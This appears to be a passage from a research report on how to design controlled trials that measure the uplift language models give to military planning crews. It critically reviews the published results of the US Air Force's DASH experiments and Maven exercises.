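A trial of a language model could follow the same pattern, keeping the platform, the crews and the enemy the same and adding only the model. In the Link 16 case, pilots told Gonzales and colleagues that the link let them use new tactics, such as sending the wingman to attack instead of keeping him back on guard. Those tactics count as part of the link's effect, because pilots could not have used them so well without it. Any gains from giving the Link 16 pilots extra training would not have counted. Crews in a language-model trial should therefore be free to change how they work, but they shouldn't get more practice, people or data than the crews they are compared with.

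### Designing the trial

Suppose an air force wants to know whether to give a language model to the crews who plan its missions on a platform like Maven. Its testers first write down the mission question, which is whether crews with the model produce more workable plans. They then choose one main outcome, such as the share of tasks for which a crew delivers a valid plan before the deadline. A valid plan achieves the commander's aim with available aircraft and avoids protected sites. A late plan counts as a failure, so faster planning improves the score only when the crew would otherwise have missed the deadline.

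If testers choose the outcome measure after the trial, they can pick whichever one improved. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) describes an experiment in which people searched for victims with and without a language model. With the model, they rescued more victims per step, but it made almost no difference to the number rescued, adding an estimated 0.03 victims with a margin of error of about 0.4. Depending on the measure chosen, the same experiment could be reported as a success or a failure.

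Testers can catch many problems by writing a mock report with made-up data before the trial. The National Research Council's *Operational Test Design and Evaluation of the Interim Armored Vehicle*, a review of the Army's plans for testing its Stryker armoured vehicles, recommends this. It also advises against combining different measures into a single score. In the planning trial, testers should therefore keep a separate count of plans that would hit a protected site, so that improvements on other measures can't hide them.

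The crews should resemble the staffs who will use the model, including in their mix of specialities. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes planning exercises at the Marine Corps staff college in which a few students had a language model. Students used it more when they were working outside their own field. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. A trial that puts officers in unfamiliar jobs could therefore overstate the benefit to a fully staffed headquarters. Testing only experts could understate the benefit to a small headquarters, where officers may have to work outside their own field.

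Most of the Marine students also struggled to get useful work out of the model because they had little experience with it. Testers should train crews on the model until they reach a set standard, and give the crews without it the same number of hours' practice on the platform. All crews should get the same deadline and information. If engineers load manuals into the model, for example, the other crews need those manuals in searchable form, or the trial will partly measure the value of having the manuals.

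The testers then pair crews of similar experience and toss a coin to decide which crew in each pair gets the model. Random assignment, which METR and Hong et al. also used, stops the keenest crews from choosing the model and making it look more useful than it is. Pairing helps when there are few crews, because chance alone can put most of the experienced crews in one group.

Testers should assign the model to whole crews rather than to individual plans, because a crew that uses it for one plan may carry its ideas into the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) showed that switching a tool on and off from case to case gives biased results if people gradually come to trust it too much, tire of its alerts or learn when to rely on it. Of the 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions it reviewed, only 51 dealt with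 such changes in behaviour.

Both groups also need to work during the same period. The Army had planned to test the Stryker brigade and its comparison force at different times of year, and the National Research Council panel warned that this could confuse the effect of the season with the effect of the vehicle.

Crews will know whether they have the model, but the people scoring their plans don't need to. A clerk can copy every plan into the same template and remove references to the software. The wording might still reveal which plans had the model's help, so testers should ask the scorers to guess. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed. At least two people should score each plan separately, to show how much scores depend on the scorer. Some scoring needs hardly any judgement, because testers who invent a scenario know the facts. For example, they can plant a report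 that a warehouse has become a clinic, then check whether the plan avoids the building.

The testers publish every result they planned to collect, including the failures. They count each crew in its assigned group, even if the crew ignored the model. Marine students who were still using the model late in the planning process reported better answers from it, but Chapa and Cantu suspect that these students were self-selected. Counting only persistent users would compare the keenest officers with ordinary ones. It would also hide a weakness, since a model can't improve the plans of crews that don't use it.

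### Helping people or replacing them

A contest between a model and a crew tests whether the model could replace the crew, not how much it would help them.

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) compared four image analysts with a system built for the Brazilian Air Force on a small language model that runs without the internet. Both the analysts and the system answered ten questions from a manual on identifying radars and other electronic equipment. Three analysts got all ten right and the fourth got eight. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The system got eight right in 7.1 minutes. Its score equalled that of the lowest-scoring analyst, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. The system took 20.3 minutes when it also had to justify its answers, and analysts would need those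 justifications to check its work.

As a replacement, the system would have been faster but somewhat less accurate than the average analyst. As an assistant, it could have helped the three analysts with perfect scores only by saving them time, and only if they could check its answers faster than they could look them up themselves.

Dantas and colleagues have designed a study of analysts working with the system but have not yet run it. Four analysts who have already written a report on a target by hand will repeat the task with the system's help. They may do better the second time only because of practice.

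### Letting each crew work both ways

A crossover trial separates the model's effect from the effect of practice by having half the crews start with the model and half without it, then swapping them. In an invented example, the model adds 6 percentage points to the share of valid plans and a day's practice adds 7.

| Order | First day | Second day | With model minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model, then with it | 50% | 63% | 13 points |
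| With the model, then without it | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

The model's true effect is 6, the average of 13 and −1. If every crew had started without the model, the testers would have reported an effect of 13.

Crews need a new scenario on the second day, and testers should use each scenario equally often with and without the model, in case one is easier. The people playing the enemy also learn, so the National Research Council panel suggested using a separate enemy group for each force in the Stryker test. It also suggested alternating teams between the two forces from one trial to the next.

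A crossover can still give a misleading result if the model has a lasting effect on the crews who use it first. For example, they might learn from it to check fuel more carefully and score 61% without it the next day instead of 57%. The average gain would then fall from 6 points to 4, because the testers would be comparing the model with crews it had already improved. If the crews instead got out of practice at working alone, the trial would overstate the model's value. Using only the first day's results avoids this problem, but it discards half the data and means crews can no longer be compared with themselves.

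Wang and Baiocchi treat these lasting effects as something worth measuring, and define four effects of a tool.

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Immediate | People using the tool for the first time, and people who have never had it |
| Habituation | People who have used it all along, and people using it for the first time |
| Global | People who have used it all along, and people who have never had it |
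| Skilling | People who have just lost it after long use, and people who have never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a model adds 2 points on the first day and a total of 8 after a month, habituation accounts for 6 of the 8. The skilling effect matters to any force that might lose its connection to the model during a war.

Wang and Baiocchi's proposed trial can measure all four. Some people always have the tool and some never do, while others start or stop using it on staggered dates. The mathematics assumes an unchanging tool that recommends a single decision. Many language models don't fit that description, but Wang and Baiocchi say the same concepts apply to them.

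### Separating the model from the older AI

Maven had image recognition and an algorithm for ranking available forces before it had a language model. A four-way trial can separate the contributions of the older AI and the language model by testing the system with neither, with each alone, and with both. The figures here are again invented.

| Share of valid plans | Without language model | With language model | Model's effect |
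|---|---|---|---|
| Platform alone | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Platform with older AI | 58% | 63% | 5 points |

The older AI adds 8 points by itself and the language model adds 10, but together they add only 13. The difference between the model's two effects is called the interaction:

interaction = (63 − 58) − (60 − 50) = −5 points

A negative interaction could mean that the two tools fix some of the same mistakes. A positive one could mean that they work better together, for instance if the model makes the image detections easier to use. A trial that compared only two conditions, the platform alone and the full package, would find a 13-point difference but couldn't show how much each tool contributed.

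The Army's Stryker test compared a brigade that had Stryker vehicles with a light infantry brigade, but the two also differed in their organisation and information networks. The Army believed that better information would make up for the Stryker's thin armour, and a National Research Council panel pointed out that the test couldn't check this. The panel recommended running some missions with the network switched off. Waiting for the network to break down would not be enough, since equipment may be more likely to fail in bad weather or hard fighting. For the same reason, testers shouldn't rely on accidental outages to measure a language model's contribution.

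Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether testers measure the gain as a difference or as a multiple. In the F-15 trials, Link 16 added more to the kill ratio by night (5.8) than by day (5.0), but it multiplied the ratio by 2.6 in both cases. Testers should choose the measure before they see the results.

### How many plans are enough?

Suppose that 50% of plans are valid without the language model and the testers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. They use the usual 5% significance level, which means that if the model makes no difference, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it does. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each plan is independent of the others, each group needs:

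(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 plans

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.1 is the rise the testers want to detect. Because they divide by the square of that rise, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many plans.

Plans from the same crew are not independent, because a good crew tends to produce good plans. The within-crew correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that a crew's results are no more alike than those of different crews and 1 means that they are all the same. If the correlation is 0.1 and each crew produces ten plans, the testers must multiply the sample by:

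1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

Each group then needs about 730 plans from 73 crews, or 146 crews in all. Asking each crew for more plans would reduce the number of crews needed, but never below about 39 per group.

Testers rarely know the correlation in advance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a trial of AI advice to clinicians, allowed for a correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 when it set a target of 250 participants. At 0.4, the planning trial would need about 1,770 plans per group, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation could be well worth running. The sepsis trial needed only 250 participants partly because it was designed to detect a larger effect, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 64%. It also graded the quality of each decision, which gives more information than marking it valid or invalid.

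Most military exercises are far smaller than this. With ten crews, five in each group, and ten plans from each crew, a real rise from 50% to 60% would have only about an 11% chance of reaching significance. The observed gap would have to be about 27 points to be significant, nearly three times the true effect. A small exercise can therefore miss a real benefit, as the biology trial could have. If it does find a significant gain, the measured gain is probably larger than the true one.

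The National Research Council panel expected the Stryker trials to be too few for a simple statistical test to settle whether to begin full production. It wanted the Army to publish estimates with margins of error and to use other evidence too. It also criticised the Army for dividing the trials among missions in the proportions expected in the field, because many trials then took place in conditions where the Stryker had no expected advantage. Testers of a language model could concentrate on document-heavy tasks, where they expect an advantage. They would learn more about how much the model can help, but would have to adjust the result to estimate its average benefit across all staff work.

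A crossover trial, in which each crew plans both with and without the model, needs fewer crews. If each crew produces five plans each way, about 70 crews could replace 146, assuming that each crew's ability stays the same and that the model helps every crew by a similar amount. A four-way trial can also test whether the older AI changes the language model's effect, but detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many plans as detecting an average effect of the same size, and about 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large. For a small exercise, it is usually better to keep the older AI running in both groups and vary only the language model.

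### Live, simulated and mixed trials

A live trial uses real people and equipment in the field. In a simulated trial, real officers can use their usual software while a computer generates the reports, the aircraft and the enemy. A mixed trial combines the two, for instance by adding a few real aircraft to a simulated force. The National Academies urged the Air Force to invest in mixed environments, mainly so that it could retrain and maintain its AI quickly.

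Simulation is better suited to testing a language model than a gun, because much of the model's work takes place on a screen. Testers can run the same scenario many times with different crews, and they know the ground truth. They still need real crews, because the model's effect depends on the people using it. They should also write new scenarios, since a model may have learned published ones during training.

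Before relying on a simulation, testers need to validate it, which means checking that its results are close enough to reality for the purpose. They state the purpose and the largest acceptable error, run some live trials under the same conditions, and compare the results. They shouldn't use live trials that engineers used to build the simulation, because it will probably match those anyway. A trial of uplift also needs the simulation to get the difference between the two groups right.

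| | Valid plans without model | With model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live trial | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Simulation whose enemy is too weak | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| Simulation whose reports are too tidy | 50% | 68% | 18 points |

A simulation whose enemy is too weak makes crews look too good both with and without the model, but it still measures the difference between them correctly. A simulation whose reports are too tidy exaggerates the model's value, because real reports contain misspelt names, contradictions and missing pages. Testers who checked only the crews without the model would accept the simulation with tidy reports.

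A few live trials can't isolate the language model's contribution by themselves, because their margin of error may be too wide to tell 10 points from 18. Testers can also compare details they observe many times, such as how many errors each report contains and how long crews spend on each step.

Official guidance is incomplete. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that results from tests of AI are hard to generalise, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. It leaves the testing of generative AI, including language models, to later editions, along with more detail on validating data and models.

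### Combining several small trials

If no single exercise is large enough, testers can combine several using Bayesian statistics, starting with a stated belief about the model's effect and updating it with each result. Suppose the uplifts in three ten-crew exercises are 20, 2 and 8 points. The average is 10 points, with a margin of error of about ±15. An analyst who had expected an effect between −20 and 20 points would now estimate it at about 6 points, with an 84% chance that the model helps. This estimate is more useful to a commander than three separate reports of "no significant difference".

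When the data are thin, the answer depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who had expected an effect between −6 and 6 points would now estimate about 1 point, with a 67% chance that the model helps. Analysts should therefore publish their starting beliefs and show how the answer changes under different ones.

Pooling results can't correct a flaw that all the exercises share. If scorers in all three knew which plans had the model's help and favoured them, the combined estimate would be as biased as the separate ones but look more certain. The trials must also measure similar things. The National Research Council panel warned the Army not to combine contractors' repair times with soldiers' until it had shown that the two were close. Bayesian methods can allow for some variation in the model's true effect between exercises, but three exercises are too few to estimate that variation well.

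### Military trials in 2025 and 2026

The US Army's staff college ran one of the few published comparisons involving a language model. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), 14 students with minimal AI help took about 5 hours (roughly 70 staff hours) to analyse a mission and prepare a briefing. Two students with AI agents built on a Palantir platform took 2 hours (4 staff hours), including an hour to set up the agents.

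The AI-assisted pair's briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the larger team's, or 90% with graphics-heavy slides excluded. Because the rating used the larger team's briefing as the standard, it was poorly suited to showing where the pair had done better. According to the article, the pair's problem and mission statements were clearer.

The saving in staff time is so large that AI probably explains some of it, but the experiment can't show how much. There was only one team of each kind, and the teams differed in size as well as in their use of AI. Two people working without AI might also have finished sooner than 14, since they would have had less to coordinate, though their briefing would probably have been less detailed. Adding a pair without AI and a team of 14 with it would help separate the effect of AI from that of team size. The experiment would also need several teams of each kind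 to rule out chance.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a randomised experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public, had a stronger design but a much simpler task. Each participant identified aircraft in ten images. In most conditions they then received a recommendation and could change their answer, while a control group got no recommendation. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, whether they described its source as an AI or a human analyst, and how well tested they said that source was. This separates the effect of good advice from the effect of believing it came from an AI, which comparing results with and without AI can't do. The experiment only tested advice on identifying aircraft, so it gives little idea of how much a language model would help a planning staff.

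The Air Force's DASH 2 experiment tested tools that helped crews choose a weapon for each target. It compared crews with and without this help on speed, quantity and quality, according to the Department of War. An Army brigade staff, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes using AI to help produce three sets of orders in about 23 hours each during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Measuring the AI's contribution would require times and quality scores from similar staffs working without it. An army that sends many brigades through the same training centre could collect these by randomly choosing which brigades use the model.

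### Cost, secrecy and artificiality

Taking 146 crews away from their normal work would be expensive. But the Air Force flew 12,000 sorties to evaluate a data link, and a planning trial needs few or no aircraft. Testers can also run the trial during exercises that are already scheduled.

A staggered rollout is cheaper still. If an army plans to give the model to 12 brigades over a year, it can draw lots to choose which three get it each quarter, then compare brigades that have the model with those still waiting. Without the draw, the keenest or best-equipped brigades would probably go first, which would skew the comparison. Comparing brigades in the same quarter keeps a change of season or training schedule from being mistaken for an effect of the model. Some commanders may object to withholding a useful tool from their troops, but every brigade eventually gets the model.

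Twelve brigades are still a small sample, and those waiting may pick up tips from the others or use another chatbot. The model should also stay the same throughout the year, which is hard to arrange. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an AI agent with a memory can change from one week to the next even if nobody updates it. Testers could freeze the agent's version and clear its memory on a fixed schedule, though this might make the agent less useful.

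Testers can publish the design, the number of crews and the results with their margins of error, even when they have good reason to keep some scenarios and data secret. Some trials may need no secret material. The Air Force held its DASH 3 experiment with allies at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas, using a simulated battle, according to Nellis Air Force Base. If the scenarios stay secret, outsiders can't judge whether they were fair, so someone independent with access to them, such as the operational test office, would need to check.

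Officers may not behave in a test as they would in a war. Testers can make the work more realistic by adding time pressure, as the Air Force did in a planning experiment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some artificiality affects both groups equally, so it matters less for measuring uplift than for predicting how well either group would perform in combat.

An unfamiliar scenario may affect the two groups differently. Breaking Defense observes that people do best with familiar tasks in familiar surroundings, while AI can easily take in large amounts of new information. A fictional country with fictional forces could therefore put crews without the model at a greater disadvantage than they would face in their real work, and so exaggerate the uplift. But the opening days of a real war might be just as unfamiliar. Testers could set scenarios both in a region the crews know well and in one they have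 never studied, and report the uplift for each.

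## What did the US Air Force's battle-planning experiments measure?

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on how much new software could help its air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. It called the series DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies and a team of military programmers built the software, and battle managers tried it in a simulated battle at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. The Air Force ran two more experiments in 2026. The first, called MASH, combined the tasks from the three 2025 experiments.

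| Experiment | Date | Task | Teams building tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | April 2025 | Decide what to do about something in the battle, such as strike, rescue or resupply it | 5 |
| DASH-2 | July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for a target | 7 |
| DASH-3 | September 2025 | Build a full plan around that choice, including routes, timing and supporting forces | 7 |
| MASH | May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 7 |

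The Air Force set out to measure people and software working together. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part in DASH-1, proposed measuring how many decisions the combined team recognised or missed, how fast and accurate it was, and how confident the operators felt about the result. The laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), an invitation to a forerunner in September 2024, stated the hypothesis that changing the software would change the team's performance from a baseline. This is close to a test of marginal uplift, except that the Air Force was adding a whole software tool, which might not contain a language model.

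### DASH-1

American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment. Programmers then spent about a week writing software, which the battle managers used in similar but not identical scenarios.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports the results as described by Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the organising team. Average decision time fell seven-fold when people used the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid answers. Its errors were "on par with human error".

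Only the seven-fold figure describes people using the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems people could address, but Cannon's figure was for the software's own responses. People may not have had time to read all those responses. If the software and the people had the same error rate, three times as many valid answers would also mean three times as many invalid ones for somebody to reject.

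The battle managers always worked without the tools first, and they spent part of the sprint advising the programmers on the same kind of problem, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to have made them seven times as fast in a week, so the software probably saved time, but the true saving could be smaller than the published figure.

### Two accounts of DASH-2

The second experiment asked battle managers to choose from an unusually wide range of weapons, including Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), which is based partly on first-hand observation, reports that developers sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulations and used their comments to improve the software.

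The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results. Four days after the Air Force released them, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the organising team, gave reporters a more cautious account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported his figures.

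| | Official release | Major General Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Software's speed | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as people produced | 10, against 3 from people |
| Quality | "On par with human performance" | Not all completely viable |
| Room for improvement | One change would have raised a tool's valid recommendations from 70% to over 90% | Two weeks was too short to build in all the checks |

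Both accounts of the plans' quality could be true. The official release compared the software with people, while Claude judged whether a commander could use the plans without changes. The Air Force did not publish the people's error rate. If 70% of the plans from each were valid, the software would be on par with people, but 30% of its plans would still be invalid. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

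Claude gave an example of a bad plan in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. This mistake is harder to spot than an absurd one because the weapon would be a sensible choice on a clear day, so the officer checking the plan has to notice that it leaves out the weather.

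The improvement from 70% to over 90% is a prediction of what a software change would have done. Developers who have seen which recommendations failed can often find a change that corrects those particular failures, so the Air Force would need to test the corrected tool on new problems to learn whether it had improved that much.

The reported speed gains are all very large, but they vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who succeeded Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times as fast as people. It was 120 times as fast by the times Claude gave (16 minutes ÷ 8 seconds), and Breaking Defense got 400 by also counting how many plans people and the software each produced. One battle manager remembered the task taking about 10 minutes without the software, rather than 16. The officials may have been describing different tools or problems.

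The number of options is harder to interpret. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reading 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. Ohlund said the tools could rank their recommendations, so nobody would have to read them all. In that case, the most useful statistic would be how often the few top-ranked options were valid, which the Air Force has not published.

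### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best software tool. Henley's official account, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund as saying that AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, some of their problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

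The 97% is the score of the best tool from six companies, and the Air Force did not publish the others' scores. Some of the best tool's lead could be luck. For example, if six equally good tools each produced 20 plans and each plan had an 80% chance of being valid, the highest score would average about 91%. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points unless the tool produced very few plans, but the published accounts don't give the number of plans. An air force would buy the best tool, so its score is relevant, but only if the tool can repeat it on new problems. A comparison with the best human crew would also be informative.

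The operators had an hour to solve problems that were deliberately outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media (*Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*) that the organisers had mixed junior and senior operators and rotated them through the experiment.

The organisers chose such problems because they want battle managers to draw on forces from every service, which Ohlund has said future wars will require. An air battle manager can't order a cyberattack, for example, but may have to prepare one as an option for a general. The 48% is therefore some evidence of how today's crews would cope with that wider job, but it may be a poor guide to how well they do the job they trained for. The scenario included both standard and obscure tasks, so the Air Force could help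 to settle this by publishing separate scores for each.

The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the real performance data they knew. Ohlund explained that certifying new software for classified networks might take months. Keeping the experiment unclassified also made it easier for companies and allies to take part. The stand-in data were also new to the software, but it absorbed them much better. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People often forgot or misremembered these details under pressure.

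The company behind the best tool had taken particular care to put its data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form its software could use. The 49-point gap may therefore be partly due to well-organised data. In a real war, someone would have to keep such data up to date as forces moved and weapons ran out.

Weather is another reason to treat the 97% with caution. The DASH-2 simulation couldn't fully include it, so the organisers introduced problems such as closed airfields by hand. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron hosting the experiment, told SIGNAL Media that it was important to include weather correctly. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus. Neither explained whether a plan had to allow for cloud over a target to be marked as valid.

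The published accounts don't define "viable and tactically valid" either. The invitation to companies, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), listed speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as criteria, with further details to follow for participants. It set no public threshold for a valid plan. The results also omit how many crews took part, who scored the plans and whether the scorers knew which ones came from software. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error or rule out bias in the scoring.

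### People using the tools

The DASH-3 figures compare people with software. They don't show how well people planned with the software's help, although the invitation had listed the combined team's speed and accuracy among its main questions.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her estimate is consistent with the 97% figure, because she may have used a different tool and a valid plan can still need more work. But it suggests that operators expected to spend time improving the plans, which the figure of under a minute doesn't include.

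DASH-2 came closer to measuring uplift because its final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. However, the published numbers mostly describe the software's output. In DASH-1, the seven-fold cut in decision time applies to people using the tools, but Cannon gave no separate error rate for them.

| Experiment | Published figures for people alone | For software | For people with software |
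|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | None, only comparisons | More than twice the responses, three times the valid answers | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | None |
| DASH-3 | 48% valid, about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid | None |

Help from developers could also have affected the combined results. In DASH-2, some developers worked through the simulation themselves while airmen advised them. This is a sensible way to improve software quickly, but crews in a war won't have the programmers with them. The law on operational testing limits such help, but DASH was meant to teach the Air Force what to ask companies to build, not to serve as an operational test.

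### Were the tools language models?

The Air Force asked that the companies in DASH-2 remain anonymous, and it didn't name the companies in its account of DASH-3. One company, Raft, identified itself as a participant in the series. According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, Raft brought two products that together identified threats and assigned friendly aircraft to deal with them. The outputs described in the article match the task in DASH-1.

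| Software | Language model? |
|---|---|
| Raft's AI Mission System | Yes, combined with data-fusion software and AI agents |
| Raft's StarSage, which made the recommendations | Undisclosed |
| The best tool in DASH-3 | Undisclosed |
| Other companies' tools and the military team's | Undisclosed |
| The link between tools used in 2026 | Described only as software for exchanging data between tools |

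Raft reported that StarSage was 99% successful at identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds. This is the company's own figure for one kind of task. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show what the language models in the other product contributed.

Ohlund's remarks about DASH-3 suggest that some of its tools used language models. He said that his team had seen no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) but remained wary of them, particularly with language models that had not learned military jargon. But the companies could use whatever methods they liked, and conventional search and optimisation software can rank thousands of combinations of weapons, routes and fuel well. A company could also use a language model only to read the briefing documents and leave the planning to other software.

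Press reports can be misleading. The War Zone put the DASH-2 mistakes under the heading of hallucinations, although any planning software can overlook cloud cover if its programmers forget to include it. The Air Force based the DASH tasks on the Transformational Model, which the Air Force Research Laboratory describes as an account of how people make command decisions. Breaking Defense described it as a form of AI. The model divides battle management into 13 functions, and each of the 2025 experiments tested one.

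### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, combined the tasks from the first three experiments. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second matched the target with weapons or other forces, and a third built the full plan. Different companies could supply each tool, and an error in one tool's output could affect the next. This made the experiment more realistic than testing each task separately.

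Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said his team could use the tool to complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. His account is useful because it describes people using the software, but it comes from one participant, and his team had a week's practice in between. Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory, also saw a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans during the second week. The developers were improving their tools while the operators were learning to use them, so either could have contributed to the increase.

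Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the early trends resembled the previous successes, but the analysis was still under way in July and he gave no figures (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The Air Force held another DASH that month. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but it includes no results from those runs.

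The 2026 experiments produced a setup that could help measure a language model's contribution. The Air Force Research Laboratory built software that lets tools from different companies exchange data, and in MASH the operators saw the same screen whichever tool was running. Testers could then replace a tool that contains a language model with one that does the same job without one, while keeping the crew's other software the same.

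### From faster plans to better results

Three experiments with many different tools provide strong evidence that software can propose plans much faster than people. The differences in time are too large for practice or unfamiliar problems to explain. Software can still save time when its plans are checked carefully. If it takes a minute to produce a DASH-3 plan and an officer takes ten minutes to check it, the plan is ready in 11 minutes instead of 19.

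It is less clear whether the checked plans would be as good. The checkers might be the same people who produced invalid plans about half the time on these problems, so they could easily miss the software's mistakes too. DASH-3 supports the narrower claim that at least one tool, with carefully prepared data, could produce mostly valid plans for difficult simulated problems. It doesn't show that software plans better than experienced crews doing familiar work with real data.

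None of the published results show whether the plans would have made weapons more effective. One valid plan can be worse than another, for instance because it puts more aircraft at risk. Ohlund said none of the companies' DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, and he expected them to become small parts of a larger command system. The Air Force could learn more without firing a weapon by simulating the same battle with plans that crews chose using the tools and plans they chose without them, then comparing the outcomes.

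## What do exercise and combat figures from Maven show?

The Air Force tested its planning tools in simulated battles, while Maven has been used in large exercises and a war. The figures that officials and journalists quote about Maven are often impressive, but most date from before it had a language model, and only one is meant to show how much the language model added.

### Exercise figures from before Claude

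The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven's targeting tools in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The best-known figures from the corps predate November 2024, when Palantir made Claude available to defence agencies.

| Figure | When | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute to pass on a target, down from 743 | 2020 to 2024 | The corps' first exercise and its later ones |
| About 20 people matching more than 2,000 | By early 2024 | An exercise and the 2003 invasion of Iraq |
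| 80 targets an hour instead of 30 | 2024 | One officer's speed with and without Maven |
| 60% of objects identified, against 84% | 2024 | Image recognition and human analysts |

The fall from 743 minutes to less than one is by far the largest improvement in the table. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, described it at a conference in August 2024, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system sent the details to a Marine missile unit, which struck it. Sending the details took more than 12 hours. By 2024 the corps had run at least ten rounds of experiments and could do it in under a minute. Cogbill was comparing a first attempt with the result of years of practice. His figures also cover only the hand-over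 of a target from one unit to another, so better data links could account for nearly all of the gain.

The comparison with Iraq comes from Probasco's study of how the corps built Maven. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed people involved in the work between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She wrote that about 20 people had matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell. She did not say how anyone had measured performance, how many targets the 20 people handled, or for how long, and she deliberately left out details of how the software works in use.

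Later accounts made a stronger claim. Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as the 2,000. In 2026 CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Probasco's study, wrote that they had accomplished what had once required a team of 2,000. The earlier claim that they matched the older cell's performance might only mean that they took as little time over each target. To match its workload, they would have had to handle as many targets, over as large an area, as the cell did during an invasion, and an exercise against practice targets is unlikely to have tested that.

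*Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, suggests that AI could improve ammunition resupply and air sortie planning about as much as Maven improved the corps' targeting. The paper forecasts these gains but does not measure them, so its case studies are not evidence that Maven has already sped up logistics.

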